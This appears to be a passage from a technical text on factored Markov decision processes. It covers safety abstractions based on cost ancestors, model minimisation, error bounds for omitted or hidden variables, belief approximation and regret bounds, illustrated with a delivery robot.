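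Because every policy has such a counterpart, the small model gives the exact range of expected costs possible in the full model. The lowest value shows whether any policy can meet the limit. If the highest value is below the limit, every policy meets it, whatever variables the policy uses. Suppose the delivery robot starts with a cool motor and the fan on, has three steps to go, and has no action that heats the motor more than driving does. Driving at every step then gives the highest cost. The motor can't be hot before the third step, and the chance that it is hot then is 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.013. Even a neural network that uses all six variables would therefore meet a limit of 0.02.

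A designer could also require the policy to ignore the same variables as the safety model, but this usually reduces the reward. In an example from Simão and colleagues, one of two situations arises at random, with the same costs but different rewards. In the first, which has probability 0.9, the action that costs 1 also earns a reward of 1. In the second, the free action earns 1. With a cost limit of 0.1, the best policy earns 0.2 if it can distinguish the two situations and 0.18 if it can't.

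The delivery robot would lose much more, since a policy that depends only on temperature and fan can't steer towards the target. The designer can partly avoid this loss by fixing the probability of driving for each combination of temperature and fan and letting the direction depend on anything. All four driving actions heat the motor equally, so the direction doesn't change the expected cost. If handling a parcel affects the motor in the same way as resting, the policy can also choose freely between those two.

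### A compact model with a large safety model

Suppose the motor heats up faster when the robot carries a parcel. The load L becomes a parent of T, which doubles the motor's table from 6 rows to 12. This adds 12 parameters per action, or 72 in all, so the full model grows only from 98,484 parameters to 98,556.

The safety model grows much more. The search now adds L along with F, then L's other parents, which are the position P and the target G. The ancestor set is T, F, L, P and G, which is every variable except the battery. These variables have 3 × 2 × 2 × 20 × 20 = 4,800 combinations, compared with six before. The model has 98,436 parameters, 120 fewer than the full model.

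A compact model therefore may not give a compact safety model, even if each variable has few parents. The size of the safety model depends on how far back the chains of arrows leading to the cost extend. In the ring of 40 computers, each machine has only two parents, but a cost that depends on a single machine has all 40 machines as ancestors.

The experiments by Simão and colleagues include both the smallest and the largest possible safety models. In one problem with three states, moving incurs a cost of 1 and staying incurs none, whatever the state. The ancestor set is therefore empty, and all three states merge into one. In another problem, a robot crosses a grid beside a cliff and incurs a cost for walking close to the edge. The cost depends on both coordinates, the only two variables, so the safety model is as large as the original. When a limit restricts where a robot may go, the safety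 model must always include the robot's position and everything that affects its movement.

### Short horizons, fewer actions and several costs

The ancestor set covers influences over any number of steps, but with a short horizon some influences arrive too late to matter. Let $K_1$ contain the variables in the cost function, and let $K_t$ contain the variables in $K_{t-1}$ and their parents. With $t$ steps left, the expected cost depends only on $K_t$, provided the policy's choice at that point does too. In the ring of computers, suppose each step with one particular machine down incurs a cost. Over five steps, the expected cost depends only on that machine and the four before it, which together have 32 combinations of values.

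This doesn't help much with the robot whose load heats its motor. With two steps left, the relevant variables are T, F and L, but with three steps left they already include everything except the battery.

Leaving out an action can shrink the safety model more. The position and target affect the load only through the handling action. If a cost limit covers a single trip between a pick-up and a delivery, the robot doesn't need to handle parcels on the way, so the search can omit that action. The load's only parent is then itself, and the ancestor set is T, F and L. The safety model has 12 states and needs 28 parameters for each of the remaining five actions, or 140 in total. However, the designer has to divide the overall cost limit among the trips and account for the handling steps separately.

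The size of the small model also depends on how the modeller describes each action. Dearden and Boutilier split the coffee robot's move into two independent parts, one for its location and one for whether it gets wet. If a single set of rules covers both, every rule that changes the location also mentions the rain and the umbrella. The search then adds both variables, and the small model has 32 states instead of 8. Their search also considers only the conditions under which an action can change a relevant variable, so it leaves out variables that appear only in the action's other conditions.

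With several cost limits, the search starts from every variable that appears in any of the cost functions. If the delivery robot also has a limit on the number of steps it spends with its battery at the lowest level, the safety model for both limits needs T, F and B (the battery), which have 30 combinations of values. Separate models with 6 and 5 states are enough to check whether each limit is achievable alone, but not whether one policy can meet both, because each action affects both the motor and the battery.

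### Merging states instead of dropping variables

Simão and colleagues point out that the ancestor set isn't always the smallest valid abstraction. One reason is that it depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the delivery robot's model contains $D = (T + P) \bmod 3$ instead of the temperature, the ancestor set of the cost is D, P and F, which have 120 combinations of values. But merging all states with the same fan setting and the same value of $(D - P) \bmod 3$ recovers the original six states.

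*Model minimisation* can find merges of this kind because it works with blocks of states instead of variables. The algorithm in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) starts by grouping states with the same immediate reward. For a safety model, the designer would use cost instead. A block is *stable* if, for every action, all its states have the same probability of moving into any given block. The algorithm splits an unstable block into parts whose states have equal probabilities, and repeats this until every block is stable.

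The coffee robot makes a small example. Suppose each step with a wet robot costs 1. In Dearden and Boutilier's model, moving in the rain without an umbrella makes the robot wet with probability 0.9, and an attempt to pick up an umbrella in the office succeeds with probability 0.9. The rain never stops or starts, and the robot never dries off or loses its umbrella. The ancestor set contains wetness, rain, umbrella and location, so it gives 16 states. Minimisation goes further:

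- The algorithm starts with two blocks, wet and dry, of 8 states each.
- Moving takes a dry robot to the wet block with probability 0.9 if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, and with probability 0 otherwise. The dry block splits into 2 exposed states and 6 protected ones.
- In the office, trying to pick up an umbrella takes an exposed robot to the protected block with probability 0.9. At the coffee shop the probability is 0. The exposed block splits by location.

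All four blocks are now stable: wet, protected, exposed in the office, and exposed at the shop. The ancestor set has to keep rain and umbrella for every state because they matter in some states, but minimisation can ignore them once the robot is wet.

Dean and Givan prove that the algorithm separates two states only if every valid partition that respects the initial blocks also separates them. The algorithm therefore produces the unique coarsest such partition, whatever the order of the splits. They also show that dropping irrelevant variables is a restricted form of the same algorithm, in which every block must be a full assignment of values to some set of variables. Givan, Dean and Greig (2003) develop the theory further in *Equivalence Notions and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*. They define equivalence as a probabilistic form of *bisimulation*, an idea from the study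 of concurrent processes, and the minimised model can have exponentially fewer states than the original.

Some states can be merged only because of the exact numbers in the model. Guo and Leong (2010), in *An Analytic Characterization of Model Minimization in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish the coarsest partition from a "structural" one, which remains valid whatever the probabilities are. They prove that a planner can find the structural partition by removing the irrelevant variables and then separating states by every test in the remaining trees. If each kept variable has some action that leaves it unchanged, those tests separate all of that variable's values, so the structural partition is no smaller than the one from the ancestor set.

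Any further reduction requires comparing probabilities. The merges in the coffee example are fairly secure because they rest on facts such as a wet robot staying wet. But if a merge depends on two estimated probabilities both being 0.37, a little more data could invalidate it.

### How hard it is to find the smallest model

If the model is small enough to list every state, minimisation takes polynomial time. It needs fewer splits than there are blocks at the end, and the number of stability checks grows with the square of the final number of blocks. Allowing small errors makes the problem harder. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent model is NP-hard even when the original is a plain table.

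For a factored model, the algorithm has to describe each block by a logical formula, because listing the block's states would take too long. Dean and Givan prove that finding the coarsest partition is then NP-hard, even when that partition has a short description. The hard part is keeping the formulas in their simplest form. Without simplification, the algorithm can run in time polynomial in the size of its output, but the output may be needlessly long.

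Checking whether a proposed partition is valid is also hard. *The Complexity of Model Aggregation* (2000) shows that this problem is complete for a class called coNP^PP. Solving a problem in this class means determining whether a condition holds in every one of exponentially many cases, where checking a single case can be as hard as comparing a policy's expected cost with a limit. Even the coarsest valid partition may be too large to use. Kim and Dean (2001) allow blocks that aren't stable for this reason in *Solving Factored MDPs via Non-Homogeneous Partitioning*.

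The search for the ancestor set avoids these difficulties. Dearden and Boutilier estimate that its running time is proportional to the number of relevant variables times the number of action descriptions, if each action's description has bounded size. It also makes sense to run the search before minimisation and remove the variables outside the ancestor set. This doesn't change the final blocks, because the coarsest partition never separates states that differ only in those variables. A model with 4,800 states, like that of the robot whose load heats its motor, is then small enough to minimise as a table.

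## What happens when a relevant variable is dropped or hidden

The ancestor set gives exact expected costs only if the network contains every arrow that matters. Suppose the designer leaves out the load, which affects how the motor heats. When the robot drives, a warm motor turns hot with probability 0.02 if the robot is empty and 0.10 if it carries a parcel, but the safety model has a single probability for both cases. In the designer's data, the robot was loaded on 25% of the relevant steps, so the measured probability is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.04. A planner then uses this model to find a more productive policy, under which the robot is loaded on 90% of these steps. The true probability is now 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.092, more than twice the model's figure.

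More data from the old policy would not reveal the problem. With 10,000 observations, the designer would be 95% confident that the probability lies between 0.036 and 0.044, and that range is correct for the old policy.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines the probabilities of an abstract model as weighted averages over the merged states, using any weights that add up to 1. In a cost-preserving abstraction, the choice of weights makes no difference because the probabilities being averaged are equal. If an ancestor is missing, each merged state should be weighted by how often the policy visits it, so every new policy needs a new model.

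### How large the error can get

A missing variable may matter only slightly. To see how much harm it can do, let $\bar C$ and $\bar P$ be the costs and transition probabilities in the small model. Suppose that, for every state and action, the true cost is within $\varepsilon_C$ of $\bar C$, and the true distribution of the next merged state is within $\varepsilon_P$ of $\bar P$ in *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

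Take any policy in the full model and its counterpart in the small model, which has the same average action frequencies. Both models start from the same distribution. At every step, the small model's slightly wrong probabilities add at most $\varepsilon_P$ to the distance between the two distributions of merged states, and the distance from earlier steps cannot grow by itself. By step $t$ the distance is therefore at most $(t-1)\varepsilon_P$. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected costs at that step differ by at most $\varepsilon_C + (t-1)\varepsilon_P$. Adding up the steps gives

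$$|\text{true expected cost} - \text{cost in the small model}| \;\le\; H\varepsilon_C + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon_P .$$

With a horizon of 50, exact costs and a transition error of 0.001, the bound is 1,225 × 0.001, or about 1.2.

The actual error can come close to this bound. Suppose the motor can jam with probability 0.001 per step, each step with a jammed motor costs 1, and the small model leaves out jamming. The small model predicts zero cost over 50 steps, but the true expected cost is 1.21.

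A designer can restore the guarantee by lowering the cost limit. If the limit is 5, any policy that costs at most 3.775 in the small model costs at most 5 in reality. But if the lowest cost achievable in the small model is 4, no policy meets the lowered limit. The policy with that cost may well be safe, since its true cost is between 2.8 and 5.2. If the original limit is 1, the lowered limit is negative, so the designer would have to reject every policy, including one that keeps the robot still. Long horizons make this worse because the allowance grows with the square of $H$. Over 500 steps it is about 125, a quarter of the largest possible cost.

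The bound doesn't help when the load is missing from the model. The model's 0.04 is off by 0.06 when the robot is loaded, so the bound allows an error of 73.5 in a total that cannot exceed 50. Even with the best single number, 0.06, it allows an error of 49. The designer could enter 0.10 throughout, which is cautious as long as a hotter motor never lowers later costs, but this overstates the risk whenever the robot is empty.

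Abel and his co-authors give a similar bound for rewards. They merge states if, for every action, the rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ and so does the probability of moving to each merged state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$, the best policy for the merged model then loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon + 2\gamma\varepsilon(|S|-1)}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

in the original. The number of states $|S|$ appears because $\varepsilon$ limits the error for each merged state separately, and many small errors can add up. Total variation measures them all together, so the bound for costs does not need $|S|$. The two bounds also answer different questions. A loss in reward compares two policies in the same model, whereas a cost limit requires knowing what one policy costs in two models.

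As Abel and colleagues point out, their bound is meaningless once it reaches $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible total reward. For the delivery robot's 24,000 states and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound is meaningful only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.000000009. In their experiments, which merged states with similar optimal action values, much larger tolerances did no harm. In a taxi problem with 626 states, merging did not reduce the value up to a tolerance of about 0.025. Beyond that the value dropped sharply, because the merged model no longer contained information that the taxi needed to finish its trips.

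### Two safeguards with a common cause

Dropping a variable can also hide a connection between the variables that remain. Suppose the robot has a fan and a thermal switch that cuts the power to an overheating motor, and each fails with probability 0.1 on a hot day. If they fail independently, both fail with probability 0.01. If they share a fuse that causes every failure, they always fail together, with probability 0.1. If the fuse blows with probability 0.05 and independent faults cause the remaining failures, both fail with probability of about 0.053.

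The fan's table and the switch's table are the same in all three cases, so a designer who tests each safeguard separately, however thoroughly, cannot know whether to expect 10 or 100 double failures in a thousand hot days. To find out, the designer needs records of both safeguards on the same days. Statistical tests for missing arrows use such records.

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, work out when separate tables are still correct. Let $u$ stand for the omitted causes, with probabilities $I(u)$. The kept variables then have the joint distribution

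$$P(x' \mid x, a) = \sum_u I(u) \prod_k P(x_k' \mid x, a, u).$$

This is a product for any fixed $u$, but the sum over $u$ usually doesn't factor. It does factor if each affected variable has its own omitted causes and those causes are independent of one another. Adding an arrow between the fan and the switch within a time step lets the model represent the correct joint probability for that step. But a lasting cause, such as a fuse that stays blown, also links failures at different steps, and a single arrow cannot represent that link.

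### Why beliefs become correlated

The designer may know that a variable matters even though the robot cannot observe it. A *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP, describes this situation by adding observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The robot keeps a *belief*, which is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

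$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid a, s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum predicts the next state, the factor in front weights each state by how likely it makes the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Boutilier and Poole's *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations* gives the example of a robot that checks whether somebody wants coffee. The check gives "yes" with probability 0.8 if the person wants coffee and 0.1 if not. If the robot starts from even odds, a "yes" raises its belief that the person wants coffee to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. The belief contains everything in the history that is useful for later decisions, so a policy can depend on the belief alone.

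A safety model may need more variables when part of the state is hidden. If the robot judges its motor temperature from the thermometer on its casing, its actions depend on readings that also vary with the robot's position. Oliehoek and colleagues therefore require a reduced model to include every variable that directly affects the observations or the reward.

The belief also loses the model's compactness. Suppose the motor is certainly warm, the fan is equally likely to be on or off, and the fan keeps its present setting with probability 0.9. After one step of driving, the motor is hot with probability 0.25 and the fan is off with probability 0.5. The probability of both is 0.185, rather than the 0.125 it would be if they were independent, because a fan that was off made the motor more likely to heat up and is probably still off. The next values are independent only given the present state,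 which the robot doesn't know, and averaging over the possible states introduces a correlation.

Correlations spread along the arrows. In their 1998 paper *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (2013) show a small network in which a few arrows link variables that start out independent. By the third time step, every variable depends on every other, and with a shared observation this takes only two steps. They write that, in general, this happens early unless the system consists of completely separate parts. An exact belief then needs a table with a probability for every full state, as in a flat model.

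### Projecting the belief onto clusters

Boyen and Koller avoid the large table by dividing the variables into clusters and keeping a separate belief for each. Their method repeats three operations:

1. Use the network to predict the next step, starting from the product of the clusters' beliefs.
2. Update the prediction with the new observation.
3. Calculate the resulting belief for each cluster, and discard the correlations between clusters.

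Standard algorithms for Bayesian networks can often do this without listing every state. Discarding the correlations introduces an error, which Boyen and Koller measure by *relative entropy*. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is $D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$. Separating the motor from the fan in the example above adds an error of 0.085.

Such errors might be expected to build up over thousands of steps, but randomness in the system counteracts this. Consider the fan alone. If it is on, it will be on or off at the next step with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and if it is off, the probabilities are the other way round. The two distributions have 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of their probability in common. In that fraction of cases, the next setting can be treated as if it did not depend on the present one, so any earlier disagreement about the fan no longer matters.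 The *mixing rate* $\kappa$ is the smallest such overlap for any two starting states,

$$\kappa = \min_{s_1, s_2} \sum_{s'} \min\big[P(s' \mid s_1),\, P(s' \mid s_2)\big].$$

Boyen and Koller prove that each step multiplies the relative entropy between two beliefs by at most $1-\kappa$. Observations don't increase it on average. If each projection adds an error of at most 0.01 and the mixing rate is 0.2, the expected error is never more than

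$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{0.2} = 0.05,$$

however long the robot runs.

This bound is reassuring for monitoring but weak for safety. With a relative entropy of 0.05, the estimated probability of an event such as a hot motor can still be off by 0.16. The bound also holds only on average over possible observation sequences. Boyen and Koller warn that the error can be large after a very unlikely sequence, and unusual readings often precede accidents.

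The mixing rate can also be tiny or zero. If each cluster depends on at most $r$ clusters and influences at most $q$, the guaranteed rate for the whole system falls from $\kappa$ to $(\kappa/r)^q$. With $\kappa = 0.2$ and $r = q = 2$, this is 0.01, and the bound rises from 0.05 to 1. The delivery robot's motor has no bound. When the robot drives, a cool motor with the fan on cannot become hot in one step, while a hot motor with the fan off is certain to stay hot, so these two states have no possible next state in common and the mixing rate is zero. Wolfe, James and Singh (2008), in *Approximate Predictive State Representations*, restate the result for systems with actions and use the lowest mixing rate of any action, so a single action with a rate of zero removes the guarantee. They also extend the bound to models that replace hidden variables with predictions of future observations.

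In practice the method's error was far below its guaranteed bound. Boyen and Koller tested it on a model of motorway traffic whose belief state covers ten variables, in two loosely connected groups of five. When they used each group as a cluster, an update took 0.11 seconds instead of 1.72, and the error averaged 0.0007 with a peak of 0.065. The guaranteed mixing rate was only 4 × 10⁻⁸, so even an error of one in a million per step would give a bound of 25.

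The error depended heavily on the choice of clusters. Over eight runs, the two groups of five had an average error of 0.0006. Splitting them further raised it to 0.015, and using three clusters chosen without regard to the arrows raised it to 0.13. On a model of a water treatment plant, letting the clusters overlap reduced the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015, and updates were still 13 times faster than exact ones.

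### Predicting an omitted variable from history

A designer who has to leave out a variable can still use evidence about its value. Suppose a quarter of parcels are heavy and the robot cannot weigh them. At each step, a warm motor turns hot with probability 0.10 if the parcel is heavy and 0.02 if it is light. On the first warm step of a trip, the correct probability is 0.04. If the motor does turn hot, the probability that the parcel is heavy rises to 0.025 / 0.04 = 0.625, and the risk the next time the motor is warm is 0.07. After ten warm steps without overheating, the probability that the parcel is heavy is only 0.12, and the risk is 0.03. A model with a fixed probability of 0.04 is therefore wrong for most of the trip, even if the policy never changes.

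*Influence-based abstraction*, the method that Oliehoek and colleagues formalise, replaces the fixed number with a prediction from history. It applies to the omitted variables with arrows into the kept ones, here the parcel's weight $u$. The designer finds a part $D$ of the robot's history that makes the rest of its history irrelevant for predicting $u$. For the parcel, two counts for the current trip are enough: how often a warm motor turned hot, and how often it didn't. The table for a kept variable then becomes

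$$P(x' \mid x, D, a) = \sum_u P(x' \mid x, a, u)\, I(u \mid D),$$

where $I(u \mid D)$ is the predicted probability of $u$. The reduced model's state consists of the kept variables together with $D$. If $u$ affects several kept variables, they need a joint table, for the same reason as the two safeguards.

Oliehoek and colleagues prove that, after any history, the reduced model predicts the same rewards and observations as the full one, so its best policy is equally good. The proof also covers a cost function if the reduced model keeps every variable the cost depends on. Their setting has several agents and treats the other agents' fixed policies as part of the environment, with a single agent as a special case. The result holds only if the policy cannot observe the omitted variables except through the kept ones. If the robot could weigh its parcels and drove differently with heavy ones,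 the reduced model would again depend on the policy.

This approach can merge states with very different transition probabilities, which approximate abstractions like those of Abel and colleagues cannot do safely. Another option is to store the range from 0.02 to 0.10 and plan for the worst case. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses factored models with such intervals. Oliehoek and colleagues object that intervals are useful only if they are narrow, which is hard to ensure when a variable is missing.

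Exact predictions require memory. Sometimes $D$ has a short summary, as with the parcel. In another example, a Mars rover moves more reliably once a satellite has sent it a route, and it only has to remember when the route arrived. In general, though, the number of possible histories and the size of the prediction table grow exponentially with time.

Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020), in *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, train a neural network to make the predictions instead. They prove that the resulting policy loses at most

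$$2H^2 R_{\max} \max_{t, D} \sum_u \big|I(u \mid D) - \hat I(u \mid D)\big|,$$

where $\hat I$ is the network's prediction and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. With 50 steps and rewards of at most 1, this is meaningless as soon as the network's probability of a heavy parcel is off by 0.005 after any one history. The earlier bound for costs is more useful here, because the parcel's weight changes the risk of overheating by only 0.08. A prediction error of 0.0125 leads to a transition error of 0.001, and so to an error of at most 1.2 in the expected cost.

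Both bounds depend on the worst history, even if it never occurred in training. Congeduti and colleagues also give a version based on test data, but it needs enough samples of every possible history. They call for bounds based on averages instead, and their experiments suggest that these would be informative. Policies improved as the neural network's average error fell on the rover problem, on a network of four traffic lights and on a firefighting task. The rover's policy was close to optimal after six passes through the training data. However, a low average error under the policy that generated the data does not guarantee a low error under the new policy, which may lead to histories that were rare in that data.

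### Planning with hidden variables in 2025 and 2026

Factored POMDPs date back to 1996, when Boutilier and Poole described the system with dynamic Bayesian networks whose tables are decision trees. They also used trees to represent the value of a belief. With a finite horizon, that value is the largest of a set of sums. Each sum adds up one number for every state, weighted by that state's probability under the belief. Each tree stores the numbers for one sum, but there can be very many sums, because the best plan depends on what the robot observes later.

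Exact planning is still impractical for large problems. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that it is PSPACE-hard for a finite horizon and undecidable for an infinite one, so no algorithm can solve every infinite-horizon case. Approximate planners either compute values for only a sample of the beliefs the system can reach or run a tree search on simulated histories. The standard ones need a model or at least a simulator.

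Many of them also replace the belief table with *particles*, sampled states that the program moves forward by simulation. *POrTAL* (2025) does this because exact updates quickly become infeasible as the number of states grows. Particles can represent correlations that Boyen and Koller's clusters discard, but they represent rare states badly. If a hidden fault has a probability of one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 particles contains it.

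Factored structure can reduce this problem. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) samples one part of the hidden state and uses exact formulas for the rest. In a simulated search for victims in a building, a planner with ordinary particles went off course and failed to reach a room that probably contained a victim. The version with exact formulas took a more direct route. The planner also had to avoid sampling the exactly tracked part when it looked ahead, because improving the belief was not enough by itself.

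Planning is simpler when the hidden part of the state stays fixed, like the weight of a parcel during a trip. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) defines a class of problems where the state has a visible part and a hidden part that neither moving nor observing changes. The belief then needs to cover only the hidden part and changes only when an observation provides information.

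*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) applies factored POMDPs to systems that must form their beliefs from images. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) adds a causal diagram, so that a planner can represent changes in the environment as changes to particular parts of the model.

Safety limits can also apply to an agent's beliefs. *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion* (2026) trains agents to satisfy constraints on their beliefs about the state. For the delivery robot, such a constraint might allow driving only if the robot believes the probability of a hot motor is below 5%. If its model leaves out the load and uses a probability of 4%, a robot with a warm motor would pass this test before every step, even when it carries a parcel and the true probability is 10%.

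## How much data a factored model needs when its dependencies are known

If nobody knows the probabilities in the delivery robot's tables, the robot has to estimate them from experience. In a flat model, each step adds one observation to the row for one full state and action. In a factored model whose arrows the designer knows, the same step adds an observation to one row in every variable's table.

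A flat model of the six-variable robot has 144,000 rows over the six actions. The factored model, with separate parent lists for each action, has 1,908, of which 1,633 belong to handling. Whenever the robot drives east with a warm motor and the fan on, the result counts towards the same row of the motor's table, whatever the battery level, position, load and target. That row therefore collects observations from 4,000 full states.

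Suppose the designer wants 100 observations of every row, at one step per second, and can start each step in any state. The flat model needs 14.4 million steps, or 167 days. In the factored model, driving in one direction needs only 2,000 steps, because 20 well-chosen states cover every position, every target and all the rows of the smaller tables. Resting also needs 2,000 steps. Handling needs 80,000, since its two largest tables have 800 rows each. The total across all actions is 90,000 steps, or 25 hours. The safety model of motor and fan needs only 3,600 steps, or one hour. A third of the motor's rows describe a hot motor, so 1,200 of those 3,600 steps have a cost of 1 each. A real robot can't choose its states so freely, and rare rows take longer to fill.

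A program that learns the value of each action directly, without a model, can lose some of this benefit. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways of using data in deterministic systems with known rewards. They prove that using the data to rule out models first never leaves more candidate value functions than requiring each value function to satisfy Bellman's equation on the observed transitions, and sometimes leaves fewer. For flat models the two approaches are equivalent.

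They also trained neural networks on small mazes. The training data covered every move in mazes with one wall, but only the moves along the route to the goal in mazes with two walls. A network that learned values directly chose wrong actions in the two-wall mazes, while networks trained on moves simulated by a learned model chose correctly. The learned model had no built-in factored structure, but it still learned that the result of a move depends only on the current cell and the one ahead.

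### From counts to a confidence set

An estimate also needs a margin of error. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, estimate each row by the observed frequencies $\hat P$. After $c$ observations of a row for a variable with $W$ values, the true probabilities satisfy

$$\sum_{x'} \big|\hat P(x') - P(x')\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,(W\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{c}}$$

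with probability at least $1-\delta$. To be 95% confident about all 36 rows of the motor's table at once, the designer sets $\delta = 0.05/36$. If a warm motor turned hot in 10 of 100 observations, the bound on the right is 0.42. Any increase in one probability lowers others by the same amount, so the true chance of a hot motor could be as high as 0.1 + 0.21 = 0.31, or as low as zero. With 10,000 observations and the same frequency, the range narrows to between 0.079 and 0.121.

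The *confidence set* contains every factored model whose rows all lie within these distances of the estimates. For a flat row, $W$ is the number of possible next states, here 24,000. The sum on the left cannot exceed 2, so the formula doesn't rule out any values for a row until that row has about 8,300 observations. A designer who knows that most of those next states are impossible can get a tighter bound, but the factored model already contains much of that knowledge.

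Multiplying six uncertain tables might seem to make the errors much worse. Osband and Van Roy show that the error in the product is at most the sum of the errors in the tables. The proof replaces one table at a time, using the inequality

$$|\alpha_1\alpha_2 - \beta_1\beta_2| \le \alpha_2|\alpha_1-\beta_1| + \beta_1|\alpha_2-\beta_2|.$$

If the motor's row is off by 0.02 in total variation, the battery's by 0.01 and the rest are exact, the distribution over full next states is off by at most 0.03.

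### Exploring until the rows are known

The robot still has to reach the states that supply the missing observations. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (Kearns and Koller, 1999) gave the first method with a guarantee that depends on the size of the tables instead of the number of states. A row is *known* once it has enough observations for its estimates to be accurate with high probability. In a state where some action would use an unknown row, the robot tries such an action. Each of these steps adds an observation to an unknown row, so the number of rows limits how many such steps the robot can take.

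The difficult case is a state where every relevant row is known but unknown rows remain elsewhere. The program then builds a model of the known part. Each variable gets an extra value, which it takes as soon as the robot uses an unknown row for it, and which it then keeps for ever. This marks the edge of the program's knowledge without giving up the factored form. The program plans twice with this model:

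- To exploit, it keeps the ordinary rewards but gives no positive reward once any variable has the extra value.
- To explore, it gives a reward only when a variable has the extra value.

Kearns and Koller prove that some policy either earns almost the optimal reward while staying within the known rows or has a guaranteed minimum chance of reaching an unknown row within the horizon. That minimum can be small. It is one in 2,000 with 50 steps, a three-part reward of at most 1, and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1 per step.

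The method needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of table entries, the horizon and the required accuracy. Its computing time is also polynomial in these quantities, but only because Kearns and Koller assume a planner that returns a nearly optimal policy and count each call to it as a single operation.

The method is impractical even though its data requirement grows only polynomially. The proof requires each entry to be accurate to within roughly $(\varepsilon / (H^2 n W))^2$, for $n$ variables, rewards of at most 1 and an error of $\varepsilon$ in the average reward per step. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $H = 50$, this comes to about $10^{26}$ observations per row for the delivery robot. Adding up the table errors and applying the error bound used earlier for costs gives a looser requirement of about 26 million observations per row, which is still far more than the robot could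 collect.

### Optimism and regret

Later methods start planning before the rows are known. An *optimistic* program plans with the model in the confidence set that predicts the highest reward. The robot does well if that prediction is right, and otherwise it collects observations of the rows that caused the error, which shrinks the set. Applied to costs, however, the same rule would make a rarely tried action look harmless.

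*Posterior sampling* is an alternative that starts from a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. Before each episode, the program draws one model at random from the updated distribution and follows that model's best policy. Osband and Van Roy analyse both methods.

They measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost during learning compared with always following the best policy. To put the results in one notation, let $N$ be the total number of steps, divided into episodes of length $H$, and let $n$ be the number of variables. Each variable has at most $W$ values and a table of at most $J$ rows, counting rows for different actions separately. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1.

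A rough calculation explains the form of the bounds. After $c$ observations, the error in a row is about $1/\sqrt{c}$, so the errors over the row's first $c$ uses add up to about $2\sqrt{c}$. If $N$ steps are spread evenly over $J$ rows, the total is about $2\sqrt{JN}$. A transition error can affect the reward for the rest of the episode, which multiplies the total by $H$. Summing over the $n$ tables multiplies it by $n$, and the width of the confidence set multiplies it by $\sqrt{W}$. Without constants and logarithms, the result is Osband and Van Roy's bound of $nH\sqrt{JWN}$.

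The table below applies the bounds to the ring of 40 computers, where the reward is the share of machines that work. With 41 actions, $J = 4 \times 41 = 164$. The third column gives the number of steps needed for the bound on the average loss to fall to 1 per 50-step episode. These numbers leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing the rows.

| Method | Regret | Steps for the ring | Planning |
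|---|---|---|---|
| Best flat methods | $\sqrt{H\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert N}$ | 6 × 10¹⁸ | every full state |
| Osband and Van Roy, posterior sampling | $nH\sqrt{JWN}$ | 3 × 10¹² | a factored planner |
| Factored UCBVI | $nH\sqrt{JN}$ | 2 × 10¹² | every full state |
| Factored EULER | $n\sqrt{HJN}$ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | every full state |
| FMDP-BF | $\sqrt{nHJN}$ | 8 × 10⁸ | every full state |
| Lower bound | $\sqrt{HJN}$ | 2 × 10⁷ | |

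Factoring saves less data when a system has few variables and some large tables. The delivery robot's largest table, the one for the target, has 900 rows across the six actions, and the FMDP-BF bound on the number of steps is about 4% of the flat bound.

*Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Tian, Qian and Sra, 2020) introduces factored UCBVI and factored EULER. Both algorithms remove $\sqrt{W}$ by controlling the error in the expected value of the next state, which is a single number, instead of the error in the whole distribution. They add a bonus to actions that use poorly sampled rows. This bonus is the sum of a term for each table and a term for each pair of tables. The pairwise terms are needed because errors in two tables can interact. They matter early on and then shrink quickly.

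EULER also uses the fact that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $H$, so the variances of its steps can add up to at most about $H^2$. Bounding each step's variance separately would give $H^3$, so this saves a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the regret.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced FMDP-BF. It shows that the variance of the next value splits into one part per variable, and that these parts, summed over the whole episode, still total at most $H^2$. If most of the uncertainty comes from the motor, little can come from the battery. This shared limit saves a further factor of $\sqrt{n}$.

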